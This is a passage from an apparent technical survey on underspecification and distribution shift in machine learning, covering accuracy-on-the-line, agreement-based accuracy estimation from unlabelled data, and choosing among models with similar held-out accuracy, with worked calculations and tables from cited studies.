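Miller and colleagues discuss the image experiments in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They agree that accuracy on some ImageNet-C corruptions varies substantially among models with similar held-out accuracy, but note that on other corruptions it has a fairly clean linear relationship with held-out accuracy. They accept that accuracy may vary more on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but cite earlier work showing that ImageNet accuracy still predicts ObjectNet accuracy across a wide range of models. They conclude that the two papers do not clearly contradict each other, and that researchers still need to find out when each pattern occurs.

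Simple arithmetic supports that conclusion. Suppose a varied group of models averages 50% under shift, with an SD of 0.5 on the probit scale, so that about two-thirds of them score between 31% and 69%. If $R^2$ is 0.996, the SD around the line is

$$0.5\sqrt{1-0.996} \approx 0.032,$$

or about 1.3 percentage points near 50% accuracy. Now take only models whose held-out accuracies have an SD of 0.1 points. If the line is about as steep as the diagonal, those differences produce a spread of about 0.1 points under shift, which is tiny compared with 1.3. Within this group, $R^2$ would be below 0.01. The same line can therefore be excellent for comparing designs and useless for comparing seeds.

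The 50 ResNet-50 models and 30 BiT models allow a check with real numbers. If a line has slope $s$ on the probit scale, a small spread in held-out accuracy produces a spread under shift of

$$\mathrm{SD}' \approx s\,\frac{\varphi(z')}{\varphi(z)}\,\mathrm{SD},$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the probits of the two accuracies and $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve. The slope can be estimated by drawing a line through the average ResNet-50 and the average BiT. For pixelated images, the probits rise from 0.703 to 1.089 on held-out data and from −0.852 to 0.138 under shift, so the slope is 0.990/0.386, or 2.6. A held-out SD of 0.1 points should then give an SD of 0.23 points on pixelated images.

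| Test of ResNet-50 | Estimated slope | SD predicted by the line, points | Observed SD, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixelated | 2.6 | 0.23 | 2.4 |
| Changed contrast | 3.2 | 0.17 | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 3.4 | 0.19 | 0.7 |
| Changed brightness | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 1.8 | 0.19 | 0.2 |

Two points give only a rough slope, and BiT's extra pretraining may put it above the line for models trained on ImageNet alone. If so, the true slopes are smaller, and the predicted spreads should be too. Even with the slopes used here, the observed spread is ten times the prediction for pixelated images and three to five times the prediction for the other three corruptions.

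The predicted and observed SDs match on ObjectNet, which seems to favour Miller and colleagues, but the prediction assumes that the whole held-out SD reflects real differences between models. If the real differences are only about a third as large as that SD, as among Jordan's ImageNet models, the linear trend accounts for about 0.06 of the 0.2 points.

How much underspecification matters in practice depends on which models an engineer is choosing between. BiT beats ResNet-50 by 26 points on ObjectNet, as its higher held-out accuracy suggests it would, and the differences between seeds are negligible in comparison. On pixelated images, BiT's advantage is 36 points, but two ResNet-50 models trained with different seeds can differ by 11 points, and held-out accuracy doesn't help the engineer choose between them.

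### When higher held-out accuracy means lower accuracy under shift

A structural failure, such as the melanoma classifier's reliance on surgical ink, should make accuracy under shift fall as held-out accuracy rises, because the models that rely most on the misleading feature do best on held-out data and worst under shift. Neither Miller and colleagues nor a later large study by Wenzel and colleagues found a clear example of this.

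Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that such studies examined too narrow a selection of models. They took ten networks that other researchers had trained on Camelyon17 with different seeds, and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten further seeds and between one and ten epochs. For nearly every network, longer training tended to raise held-out accuracy slightly but reduce accuracy at the new hospital. When they pooled all the networks and kept only the versions trained for ten epochs, this inverse relationship disappeared, and the models had similar held-out accuracy but very different accuracy under shift.

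The models in this experiment had similar held-out accuracy. To widen the range, Teney and colleagues trained 24 last layers at a time with a penalty that made them rely on different features. The downward trend then became obvious, alongside a rising trend among weaker models. An ordinary pipeline might never produce some of these models, so they are better evidence that a trade-off exists than that a typical team will encounter it.

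Their other experiments are more relevant to such a team because those experiments used standard training methods. Four of the five further datasets showed inverse correlations to some extent. The pattern was clear on Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs in which the background is a misleading clue, and on a collection of research papers from different years. An engineer who stopped training at the epoch with the highest held-out accuracy would often have missed the best model for the new data.

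Wrong labels can have a similar effect. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) used a version of the satellite collection on which Miller and colleagues had found an $R^2$ of 0.984. In this version, the region of the world was a misleading clue to what the image showed. Sanyal and colleagues corrupted labels with probability 0.5 and trained over 400 models. Among models that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher held-out accuracy tended to have lower accuracy under shift. With clean labels, the correlation was positive. With noisy labels, it was weaker but still positive when early stopping, stronger regularization or a smaller network kept the model from memorizing them all.

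To memorize a wrong label, a model has to use something that distinguishes that example from the others, often a feature unrelated to the task. Sanyal and colleagues prove how this can hurt a linear classifier that gives weight to $m$ such nuisance features. Let the size of each weight be between $\tau$ and $M$. Suppose the shift changes only the nuisance features and, on average, pushes against the classifier's weights, with an average push of at least $\gamma$ per unit of weight. The score of a positive example then falls by at least $m\tau\gamma$ on average, while its random variation is at most about $\sigma M\sqrt m$, where $\sigma$ measures the randomness of the shift in one feature. If no positive score exceeds $C$, and $m\tau\gamma$ is larger than $C$, the probability that the shift reverses a positive prediction is at least

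$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{(m\tau\gamma - C)^2}{2m\sigma^2M^2}\right).$$

The average fall grows like $m$ and the random part only like $\sqrt m$, so a classifier that uses many nuisance features will get most of these examples wrong. A larger dataset with the same rate of label errors contains more wrong labels to memorize. In simulations, adding more data with noisy labels raised held-out accuracy and reduced accuracy under shift. Few teams would knowingly train on labels as bad as those in the satellite experiment, and the correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy under shift also turned negative only at the higher noise levels on a handwritten-digit task.

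### Groups hidden inside an average

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models on each of six datasets in which one group of examples was much more common than another. In one dataset, most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors, so the minority group was outdoor cats and indoor dogs. When they plotted accuracy on the minority against accuracy on the majority, the models fell along a curve shaped like a crescent moon. A stronger misleading correlation in the training data made the curve more pronounced. They present this as an extension of the earlier findings because the relationship was still precise, though not linear.

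In their typical set-up, the majority made up 90% of the training distribution and 50% of the test data under shift:

$$\mathrm{acc} = 0.9\,a_{\text{maj}} + 0.1\,a_{\text{min}}, \qquad \mathrm{acc}' = 0.5\,a_{\text{maj}} + 0.5\,a_{\text{min}}.$$

Suppose a change to the pipeline raises majority accuracy by 1 point and lowers minority accuracy by $x$ points. Held-out accuracy rises if $x$ is less than 9, and accuracy under shift falls if $x$ is more than 1, so both happen when $x$ is between 1 and 9. Liang and colleagues found ranges in which higher majority accuracy consistently went with lower minority accuracy.

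Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many benchmarks can't reveal whether models rely on misleading correlations, because the shift doesn't make those correlations harmful. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives the condition for a benchmark to reveal this: the shift must reverse the misleading correlation or make it much weaker relative to the noise. When it does, the strong positive line between held-out accuracy and accuracy under shift disappears. Most of the benchmarks examined in the 2025 paper still show a line. Such a line is useful to a team whose deployment resembles the benchmark, but it isn't evidence that the models would stay accurate if rulers disappeared from the mole photographs, unless the benchmark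 includes a change of that kind.

The harmful shift may also affect only some of a benchmark's examples. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which images under shift each one classified correctly. They then ran an automated search for a subset of images on which accuracy fell as held-out accuracy rose, and checked the result on models not used in the search. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 over the whole test set but −0.60 on a subset with 77% of the images. If accuracy on that subset falls by 2 points, accuracy on the remaining 23% has to rise by more than 6.7 points for the overall average to rise.

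The program searched for subsets with this property, so their size is more informative than their existence. The largest subset with a clear negative correlation contained about three-quarters of the X-rays, half of a set of online comments and only 6% of a set of drawings. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost none, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. It is less clear what the selected images have in common. One category of pleural condition was only slightly more frequent in the X-ray subset than in the full test set (68% versus 61%), so a hospital couldn't easily have picked out these patients in advance.

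### Telling the patterns apart

An engineer can find out which pattern applies to her own pipeline if she has labelled data from a setting close to deployment:

1. Train a varied set of models, with different designs, training lengths and amounts of data, so that held-out accuracy covers a wide range.
2. Train at least ten copies of the preferred pipeline with different seeds.
3. Plot accuracy under shift against held-out accuracy on the probit scale, for all examples and for each important group. Connect the epochs of each training run.
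4. Compare the spread among the copies with the spread that the line predicts, allowing for test-set noise.

The interpretations below draw partly on the patterns that Teney and colleagues describe.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Value of held-out accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rising line, with copies close to it | Mild shift | A good guide for similar shifts |
| Rising line, with copies widely scattered around it | Mild shift for most features, underspecified in others | Useful for choosing a design but not a seed |
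| Vertical band or shapeless cloud | Underspecification | Little use among these models |
| Falling line, or accuracy under shift that falls late in training | Structural failure or memorized label errors | Misleading |
| Flat line at low accuracy | Severe shift | No use without new data or a different method |

Faults in the data can look like underspecification. In an older version of the wildlife collection, the training and held-out sets contained photographs from the same bursts. Miller and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on that version formed an almost vertical band, and they suspect that the near-duplicates caused it by raising every model's held-out accuracy. Asare's brain-scan models may have had the same problem. Engineers should remove duplicates before interpreting a vertical band, and count independent patients, slides or cameras rather than images.

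She also needs enough models to detect a correlation. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) tested a shift in which the relation between a record's source and its label changes, and found no strong correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy under shift for the worst-performing group. But it compared only five seeds, and with five models even a correlation of 0.8 isn't statistically significant. The result therefore can't show whether the two accuracies are unrelated or have a moderately strong correlation.

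If the engineer has data from two new settings, she can check whether doing well in one predicts doing well in the other. Better models tend to score higher in both, which produces a correlation even if the settings have nothing else in common. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), a study of language models, therefore uses regression to remove the part of each score that held-out performance predicts, then correlates what remains. If the remainders from two hospitals are unrelated, a model that scores above its predicted value at one may well score below it at the other, so the engineer has to test it at both.

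## Estimating accuracy under shift from unlabelled data

An engineer who is about to install a mole classifier at a clinic can get thousands of new photographs from it in a week, but labelling each one takes a dermatologist's diagnosis or a biopsy. Without labels, she can't measure the classifier's accuracy on these photographs, but she can run several models on them and count how often the models agree.

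### Agreement on the line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that agreement between two neural networks, the share of inputs on which both give the same prediction, can often be used to estimate how far accuracy will fall. They measured agreement for pairs of networks on held-out data and on shifted data, using at least 150 networks for most shifts and 50 for ImageNet-V2. When they plotted single networks' accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on held-out data, on the probit scale, the points lay on a line for some shifts. For those shifts, the agreements of pairs also lay on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept.

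| Shift | Accuracy: slope | Intercept | $R^2$ | Agreement: slope | Intercept | $R^2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10.1 (new test set) | 0.842 | −0.216 | 0.999 | 0.857 | −0.205 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (new test set) | 0.768 | −0.287 | 0.999 | 0.839 | −0.226 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834 | −0.228 | 0.995 | 0.870 | −0.239 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.762 | −0.289 | 0.974 | 0.766 | −0.266 | 0.974 |
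| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946 | −0.309 | 0.997 | 0.972 | −0.274 | 0.993 |
| Satellite images | 0.952 | −0.163 | 0.998 | 0.954 | −0.121 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife photographs | 0.700 | −0.037 | 0.738 | 0.411 | −0.094 | 0.424 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 0.373 | 0.046 | 0.263 | 0.381 | 0.075 | 0.226 |

On the tissue slides, neither accuracy nor agreement follows a line. This makes the method more useful, because the engineer can see without any labels that agreement doesn't follow a line.

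There is no general proof that the two lines must match. Baek and colleagues found that they don't match for random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other older methods, even when both are straight. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) shows that, in random features models, the lines for disagreement and for risk can have different intercepts.

### The procedure

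The simpler of the two algorithms in *Agreement-on-the-Line* is called ALine-S:

1. Train several networks, preferably of different designs, so that they cover a range of accuracies.
2. For every pair, measure agreement on the held-out inputs and on the unlabelled inputs from the new setting.
3. Convert all the agreements to the probit scale.
4. Fit a straight line through the pairs, with slope $a$ and intercept $b$.
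5. Check the fit. If $R^2$ is low, don't rely on the estimate.
6. Convert each network's held-out accuracy with the same line:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}' = \Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}) + b\big).$$

For a network with 95% held-out accuracy (1.645 on the probit scale), the agreement line estimates accuracy on foggy images as $0.870 \times 1.645 - 0.239 = 1.192$, or 88.3%. The accuracy line, which requires labels to fit, gives $0.834 \times 1.645 - 0.228 = 1.144$, or 87.4%, so the estimate is about one percentage point too high.

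On CIFAR-10.2, the same calculation gives 87.6% from the agreement line and 83.6% from the accuracy line. Both lines fit almost perfectly, so a high $R^2$ doesn't guarantee that they coincide. On all six shifts with a good fit, the agreement line gives the higher estimate for any network with held-out accuracy above 62%, so the method is likely to overestimate accuracy.

Training many networks takes a lot of compute, but the checkpoints of one training run can replace them. Baek and colleagues saved a network's predictions at regular intervals during training and treated each checkpoint as a separate model. They used the second algorithm, described next, and its estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points for CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 points for ImageNet-V2.

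### Using pairs of models

ALine-S gives the same estimate to any two networks with the same held-out accuracy. Because a rising line preserves order, it also ranks networks exactly as held-out accuracy does. The second algorithm, ALine-D, uses each network's own agreements under shift. Let $z_i$ be network $i$'s held-out accuracy on the probit scale and $z_i'$ its unknown accuracy under shift. If accuracy and agreement share a line, then for every pair

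$$\frac{z_i' + z_j'}{2} = \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{agr}'_{ij}) + a\left(\frac{z_i+z_j}{2} - \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{agr}_{ij})\right).$$

The engineer can calculate the right-hand side, which is the pair's agreement under shift, corrected for the gap between their accuracy and their agreement on held-out data.

Each pair of networks gives one equation, so three networks are enough to solve for three unknowns. Suppose the right-hand sides are 1.1 for networks 1 and 2, 1.0 for 1 and 3, and 0.9 for 2 and 3. Then $z_1' = 1.1 + 1.0 - 0.9 = 1.2$, $z_2' = 1.0$ and $z_3' = 0.8$. These correspond to accuracies of 88%, 84% and 79%. With more networks there are more equations than unknowns, and the algorithm finds the values that fit them best.

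The next table gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points. ATC, a rival method, uses one network's confidence. It sets a threshold so that the share of held-out examples with confidence above it equals the network's accuracy on those examples, then takes the share of new inputs above the threshold as the estimate. The last column gives the error from using agreement under shift directly as the estimate of accuracy.

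| Shift | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC | Agreement alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Wildlife photographs | 5.0 | 6.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |
| Tissue slides | 5.5 | 8.3 | 11.9 | 6.8 |

ALine-D's advantage is largest on the tissue slides, where networks with equal held-out accuracy differ most. But its average error of 5.5 points is still too large to choose between those networks.

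### Disagreement between two seeds

Agreement alone can be a reasonable guide to accuracy. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks on the same data with different seeds and found that the share of test images on which a pair disagreed was close to each network's error rate. If both networks have error rate $e$ on a two-class task, disagreement could range from zero, if they make the same mistakes, to $2e$, if they never err on the same image. For networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, error averaged 33.7% and disagreement 30.7% when only the initial weights differed.

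The explanation is the calibration argument that Jordan used for the variance between runs. Among inputs that a share $q$ of runs classify as positive, calibration makes the average error rate $2q(1-q)$. The probability that two independent runs disagree on such an input is also $2q(1-q)$, so expected disagreement equals expected error when both are averaged over all $q$. Jiang and colleagues prove this for any number of classes and any test distribution, provided that the runs are calibrated as a group on that distribution.

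Under shift they may not be. When the mole classifier is deployed, for example, the border rule and the ruler rule conflict on 40% of photographs, and the border rule is always right. If a share $p$ of seeds produce the border rule, average error is $0.4(1-p)$ and average disagreement is $0.4 \times 2p(1-p)$.

| Seeds that produce the border rule | Average error | Average disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
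| 90% | 4% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 36% | 7.2% |
| None | 40% | 0% |

The disagreement rate equals the error rate when half the seeds produce the ruler rule, because half of the runs then classify each mismatched photograph as melanoma, and half of those photographs do show melanoma. At 7.2% disagreement, the error could be 4% or 36%. If every seed produces the ruler rule, the models agree on every photograph but misclassify 40% of them.

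The same problem occurs in real networks. On average, the 50 ResNet-50 models described earlier disagreed on 50.9% of ObjectNet images but misclassified 74.1% of all the images, so their agreement would suggest an accuracy of 49% instead of 26%. With pretrained networks, Jiang and colleagues found that disagreement approximately equalled error for most shifts between photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, but not for shifts from photographs to cartoons or sketches, or from sketches to photographs.

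Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the reasoning is circular. Checking whether the runs are calibrated on the new data requires labels, which an engineer could use to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the need for labels. Kirsch and Gal also trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration was worse on inputs where the networks disagreed more, and worse again on a shifted dataset. Their objection is weaker against the agreement line, which requires only that agreement and accuracy change in the same way from one dataset to the other, not that they be equal.

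### Fine-tuned foundation models

A foundation model is a large pretrained model that teams adapt to many tasks. Copies fine-tuned from one such model may be too alike for the method to work. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests three ways of making them differ: different random initial weights for the new final layer, a different order of the training data, and a different random 10% of the data. The table gives ALine-D's average error as a percentage of the true score.

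| What differed between copies | CIFAR-10 with corruptions | Questions on product reviews | Questions on Reddit posts | Sentence pairs (SNLI) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final layer's initial weights | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Data order | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Data subset | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

Only randomly initialising the final layer reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. Copies that differed in the order or subset of their training data agreed almost as much under shift as on held-out data, so their agreement line lay near the diagonal and predicted hardly any loss of accuracy. When models are trained from scratch for a long time, every source of randomness works. The difference between the sources was largest when only the final layer was trained, as in the CIFAR-10 column, and smaller when fine-tuning changed all the weights.

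Excluding corruptions on which the agreement line had an $R^2$ of 0.95 or less reduced the error on CIFAR-10 to 5.4%. The error was still 13% to 18% on four collections of office objects in different styles, though $R^2$ was above 0.95 on all four.

Fine-tuned copies of different language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, also fell on one line, so a team can use a mix of models that others have released. The method failed for pretrained image models used without fine-tuning. The paper leaves long written answers, the main output of today's chatbots, to future work.

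### Comparison with other estimators

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten estimators on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it calculated the rank correlation between the estimates and the models' true accuracies. The table shows four of the estimators. COTT compares a model's predictions on the new data with the mix of true labels in the held-out data. Dispersion measures how far apart the model places groups of inputs that it assigns to different classes.

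| Test data | Agreement on the line | ATC | COTT | Dispersion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 0.991 | 0.951 | 0.990 | 0.903 |
| ObjectNet | 0.973 | 0.794 | 0.845 | 0.689 |
| Satellite images | 0.859 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.678 |
| Waterbirds | 0.473 | 0.219 | −0.883 | 0.475 |
| Tissue slides | −0.637 | 0.296 | 0.668 | 0.747 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | −0.530 | 0.052 | −0.853 | 0.782 |
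| Datasets with correlation above 0.7 | 20 of 29 | 19 of 29 | 18 of 29 | 7 of 29 |

Agreement's correlation exceeded 0.7 on more datasets than any other estimator's, but on the tissue slides and X-rays it ranked the models in roughly the reverse of their true order. Of the four estimators in the table, Dispersion did best on those two datasets, yet its correlation on a set of online comments was −0.85. An engineer without labels cannot tell which estimator suits her data. The ten estimators also don't include plain held-out accuracy, which would rank models well wherever accuracy under shift increases linearly with it, so the high correlations may owe little to the unlabelled data.

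*Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranks six chest X-ray models at new hospitals without labels and reports rank correlations of up to 0.943. With six models, a correlation of 0.943 means the ranking was correct except for one swapped pair of neighbours. This result is promising, but it comes from very few models.

### Shared errors

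The last three datasets in the table's list of shifts all involve misleading clues or differences between hospitals. For Waterbirds, Yu and colleagues tested only waterbirds photographed on land, and for CheXpert only women who were ill, so every example in each test had the same right answer. The misleading clues seem to be the main cause of the estimators' failure, rather than the single right answer. When Yu and colleagues tested one class at a time on a collection without a strong misleading clue, agreement still ranked the models well, with correlations from 0.68 to 0.92.

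Liang and colleagues found the same thing in their experiments on majority and minority groups. Agreement matched accuracy almost perfectly when the training data contained no misleading correlation, but was higher than accuracy when it did, so the estimate was systematically too high. They attribute this to different models learning the same misleading clue, to varying degrees, and therefore making the same mistakes. For example, if every model classifies outdoor cats as dogs, the models agree but are all wrong.

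One remedy is to compare the model with something less likely to share its errors. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) uses an outside foundation model as the reference, on the grounds that a model's own outputs become biased under shift. This should help if the clue was specific to the team's training data, but not if the foundation model learned it too.

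Methods that use only unlabelled data cannot detect a change in how inputs should be labelled. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that label-free estimators commonly assume that the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed. If two hospitals had identical scans but different standards for calling a tumour malignant, each method would give both hospitals the same accuracy estimate, and the estimate would be wrong for at least one of them.

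### What the line shows about a pipeline

If the agreement line fits well across varied designs, the engineer has reason to choose the design with the highest held-out accuracy, but not to prefer one seed over another. If the line fits poorly, as on the tissue slides, she should suspect that models with equal held-out accuracy will behave differently in the new setting, and get labels from that setting before choosing one.

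The warning appears only if her models differ. If the pipeline learns the ruler rule with every seed, the models agree perfectly at both the old clinic and the new one. A few labels would expose this failure, because a model that is right on 60% of the new clinic's photographs has only a 0.6% chance of getting ten randomly chosen ones all correct.

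## Choosing one model among near-equals

If a pipeline can return both good and bad models with the same held-out score, an engineer can train several and keep a good one, provided she can tell which ones are good. D'Amour and colleagues point out that extra criteria for choosing a model from $F^*$ resolve underspecification by definition. They add that averaging all the models won't necessarily do better than choosing one carefully, because some models in $F^*$ generalize poorly.

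The procedure has four steps:

1. Before training, write down the stress tests, the limits that a model must meet, and the largest loss of held-out performance that is acceptable.
2. Train the candidates and keep those whose held-out loss is within that tolerance of the best.
3. Run the stress tests on the remaining candidates, discard any that miss a limit, and rank the rest.
4. Test the winner on fresh data that played no part in steps 2 and 3.

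Step 4 gives the score to report. If the winner fails, the engineer can't simply try the runner-up on the same data, because she would then be using that data for selection. She also has to deploy the model she tested, because retraining it, for instance to include the validation data, produces a new model that may lack the behaviour she selected for.

### How much held-out accuracy to give up

Part of any gap between two held-out scores is noise. Let $d$ be the share of $n$ test examples on which exactly one of two models is right. If their accuracies are close, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. With 10,000 examples and $d = 4\%$, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points, so a candidate 0.2 points behind the best may be just as good.

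An old rule from statistics treats all models that score within one standard error of the best as tied and picks the simplest. In simulations for *When to Repeat a Biomarker Test?* (2026), this rule picked the model that had generated the data in 184 of 200 datasets, compared with at most 162 when picking the top-scoring model. For an underspecified pipeline, the engineer would break the tie with a stress test instead of picking the simplest model.

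A significance test can also set the tolerance, but it works badly with little data. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) compared sets of 50 medical imaging models. On a breast ultrasound dataset, accuracies differed by up to 16%, but the test found no significant difference. Some of those models may be much worse than others.

A loose tolerance also has a drawback. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) proves that, for a small tolerance and a large dataset, most of the models within the tolerance have nearly as much error as it allows. The theorem covers all possible models, so it may not hold for the few that a pipeline returns. But *Horizon-Constrained Rashomon Sets for Chaotic Forecasting* (2026) also found that an intermediate tolerance worked best, because a tight one excluded useful models and a loose one let in noise.

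A sensible tolerance for treating models as near-equal is the largest loss of accuracy that the application can accept. If this tolerance is smaller than one standard error, the held-out set is too small to apply it.

### Several tests that barely correlate

Among D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 and BiT models, accuracy on one kind of image corruption hardly predicted accuracy on another. If a product must handle several kinds of corruption, few candidates will handle them all. Suppose half the candidates pass each test and the test results are independent. With three tests, one candidate in eight passes them all, and there is a 7% chance that none of 20 candidates does. With five tests, that chance rises to 53%.

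A weighted score always produces a winner, but that model usually leads by less on each test than a model selected on that test alone. If four unrelated tests vary equally between candidates and count equally, the winner's average lead per test is half as large. A weighted score also lets a strong result on blurred photographs make up for a failure on photographs without rulers. Minimum limits are better for requirements that nobody would trade away, and a weighted score can then rank the candidates that pass.

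The weight on each test should reflect how often its condition will occur in deployment and how serious an error would be there. Adding up the accuracies without weights lets the most variable test dominate the total. The ResNet-50 models' accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.4 points on pixelated images and 0.3 on brightened ones, so if the two accuracies were uncorrelated, pixelation would account for 98% of the variance in their sum.

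Limits also need a margin for noise, because a candidate whose true accuracy is exactly at the limit passes about half the time. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, requiring a score 1.6 points above the limit reduces that candidate's chance of passing to about 5%.

### Why the winner's score is too high

The candidate with the highest score is usually both good and lucky, and the luck doesn't carry over to new data. Let the candidates' true accuracies have SD $\tau$ and let the test add noise with SD $\sigma$. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) defines a score's reliability as the share of its variance that is true quality:

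$$\lambda = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

If both follow bell curves, the best of $k$ candidates appears to lead the average by $m_k\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$, where $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard bell curve. On average, its true lead is only $\lambda$ times as large. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same result and notes that it matches an equation breeders use to predict the effect of selection.

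For 20 candidates, $m_{20}$ is 1.87. If $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are both 1 point, the winner appears to be $1.87 \times 1.41 = 2.6$ points above average but is actually only 1.3 points above. Its lead will typically halve on fresh data, although the model hasn't changed.

A larger test set reduces the noise. The table assumes accuracies near 80% and uses the binomial formula.

| Test examples | Noise SD, points | Apparent lead of the winner | True lead |
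| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 2 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 6,400 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 25,600 | 0.25 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

With the smallest test set, the winning model has the largest measured lead but the smallest true lead. Training 100 candidates instead of 20 and testing them on 1,600 examples would raise the true lead to 1.8 points, but testing the original 20 on 6,400 examples would raise it nearly as much without more training.

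The same formulas show when choosing between seeds is worthwhile. The next table applies them to the best of 20 runs, using standard deviations from Jordan and from D'Amour and colleagues. It assumes a selection set as large as their test sets.

| Candidates and test | Measured SD | True SD | Apparent lead | True lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 networks, held-out | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
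| Fine-tuned BERT-Base, held-out | 0.80 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuned BERT-Large, held-out | 2.24 | 2.08 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| ResNet-50, pixelated images | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Choosing a CIFAR-10 network by held-out accuracy gains practically nothing, but choosing a ResNet-50 by its accuracy on pixelated images raises that accuracy by 4.5 points. Almost all of that gain should remain on new pixelated images.

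### Lucky seeds on digits and on Mars

Choosing a random seed for its certified robustness (the share of inputs on which small pixel changes provably can't alter the prediction) works only if seeds that score well on one set of inputs also score well on new ones. In Le and Cao's experiment, seeds' scores on the two halves of the test inputs were almost perfectly correlated for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For the Mars photographs, the correlation ranged from 0.311 to 0.834, depending on the size of the pixel change.

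The digits result is strong evidence that selection can work on digits. The Mars result is unclear because, with ten networks, a correlation of 0.311 has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.8. Scores based on all 100 inputs would be more reliable than scores based on either half.

Le and Cao argue against picking the most robust seed, because doing so treats the seed as a setting to tune and gives little confidence that the network has learned the structure of the task. This is a good objection to presenting the selected network as evidence for a training method, but a weaker one to deploying it, since a proof about the network's behaviour on an input holds regardless of how the network was chosen. The engineer still needs fresh inputs to estimate how often such proofs will succeed.

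### A trial of the procedure

Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested a similar procedure for choosing hyperparameters. He used image collections divided into domains, such as the locations of wildlife cameras, and hid one domain at a time as the target. For each target, he selected the 16 of 64 hyperparameter settings with the highest held-out accuracy on the other domains, then ranked them by a robustness score. He trained on all but one of the remaining domains, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each domain. The score was the average accuracy across these tests minus the standard deviation.

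Zaveri developed the rule on two collections and finalized it before testing it on two others. Over 14 new targets, it beat selection by held-out accuracy alone by an average of 0.097 points, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to 0.960. It did better on five targets and worse on nine. In all 14 cases, the setting it chose had a higher robustness score than the one chosen by held-out accuracy, so the score was a poor guide to performance in the new domain.

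The rule may have had little room to improve on held-out accuracy, since on the eight targets used to develop it, the setting with the highest held-out accuracy was on average only 0.94 points behind the best of the 64. Zaveri also retrained each chosen setting with five new seeds, and in 11 of the 14 cases the rule's choice was better with some seeds and worse with others. The trial therefore doesn't rule out selecting a finished model with a stress test written for a particular requirement, but it does show that a general robustness score can fail even when the engineer follows the procedure carefully.

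### How the selection rule changes a method's result

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that the choice of selection rule can change which training method looks best. They built DomainBed, a common test for methods meant to work on unseen domains, and compared nine methods on seven image collections. Each method got 20 random hyperparameter settings per hidden domain, and they repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. They selected among the 20 in three ways:

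- By accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains, which assumes that the new domain resembles them.
- By leaving out each training domain in turn, which assumes that the training domains and the new one are draws from a common population of domains.
- By accuracy on held-out examples from the hidden domain itself. They call this an oracle, because a method for unseen domains shouldn't have access to such examples.

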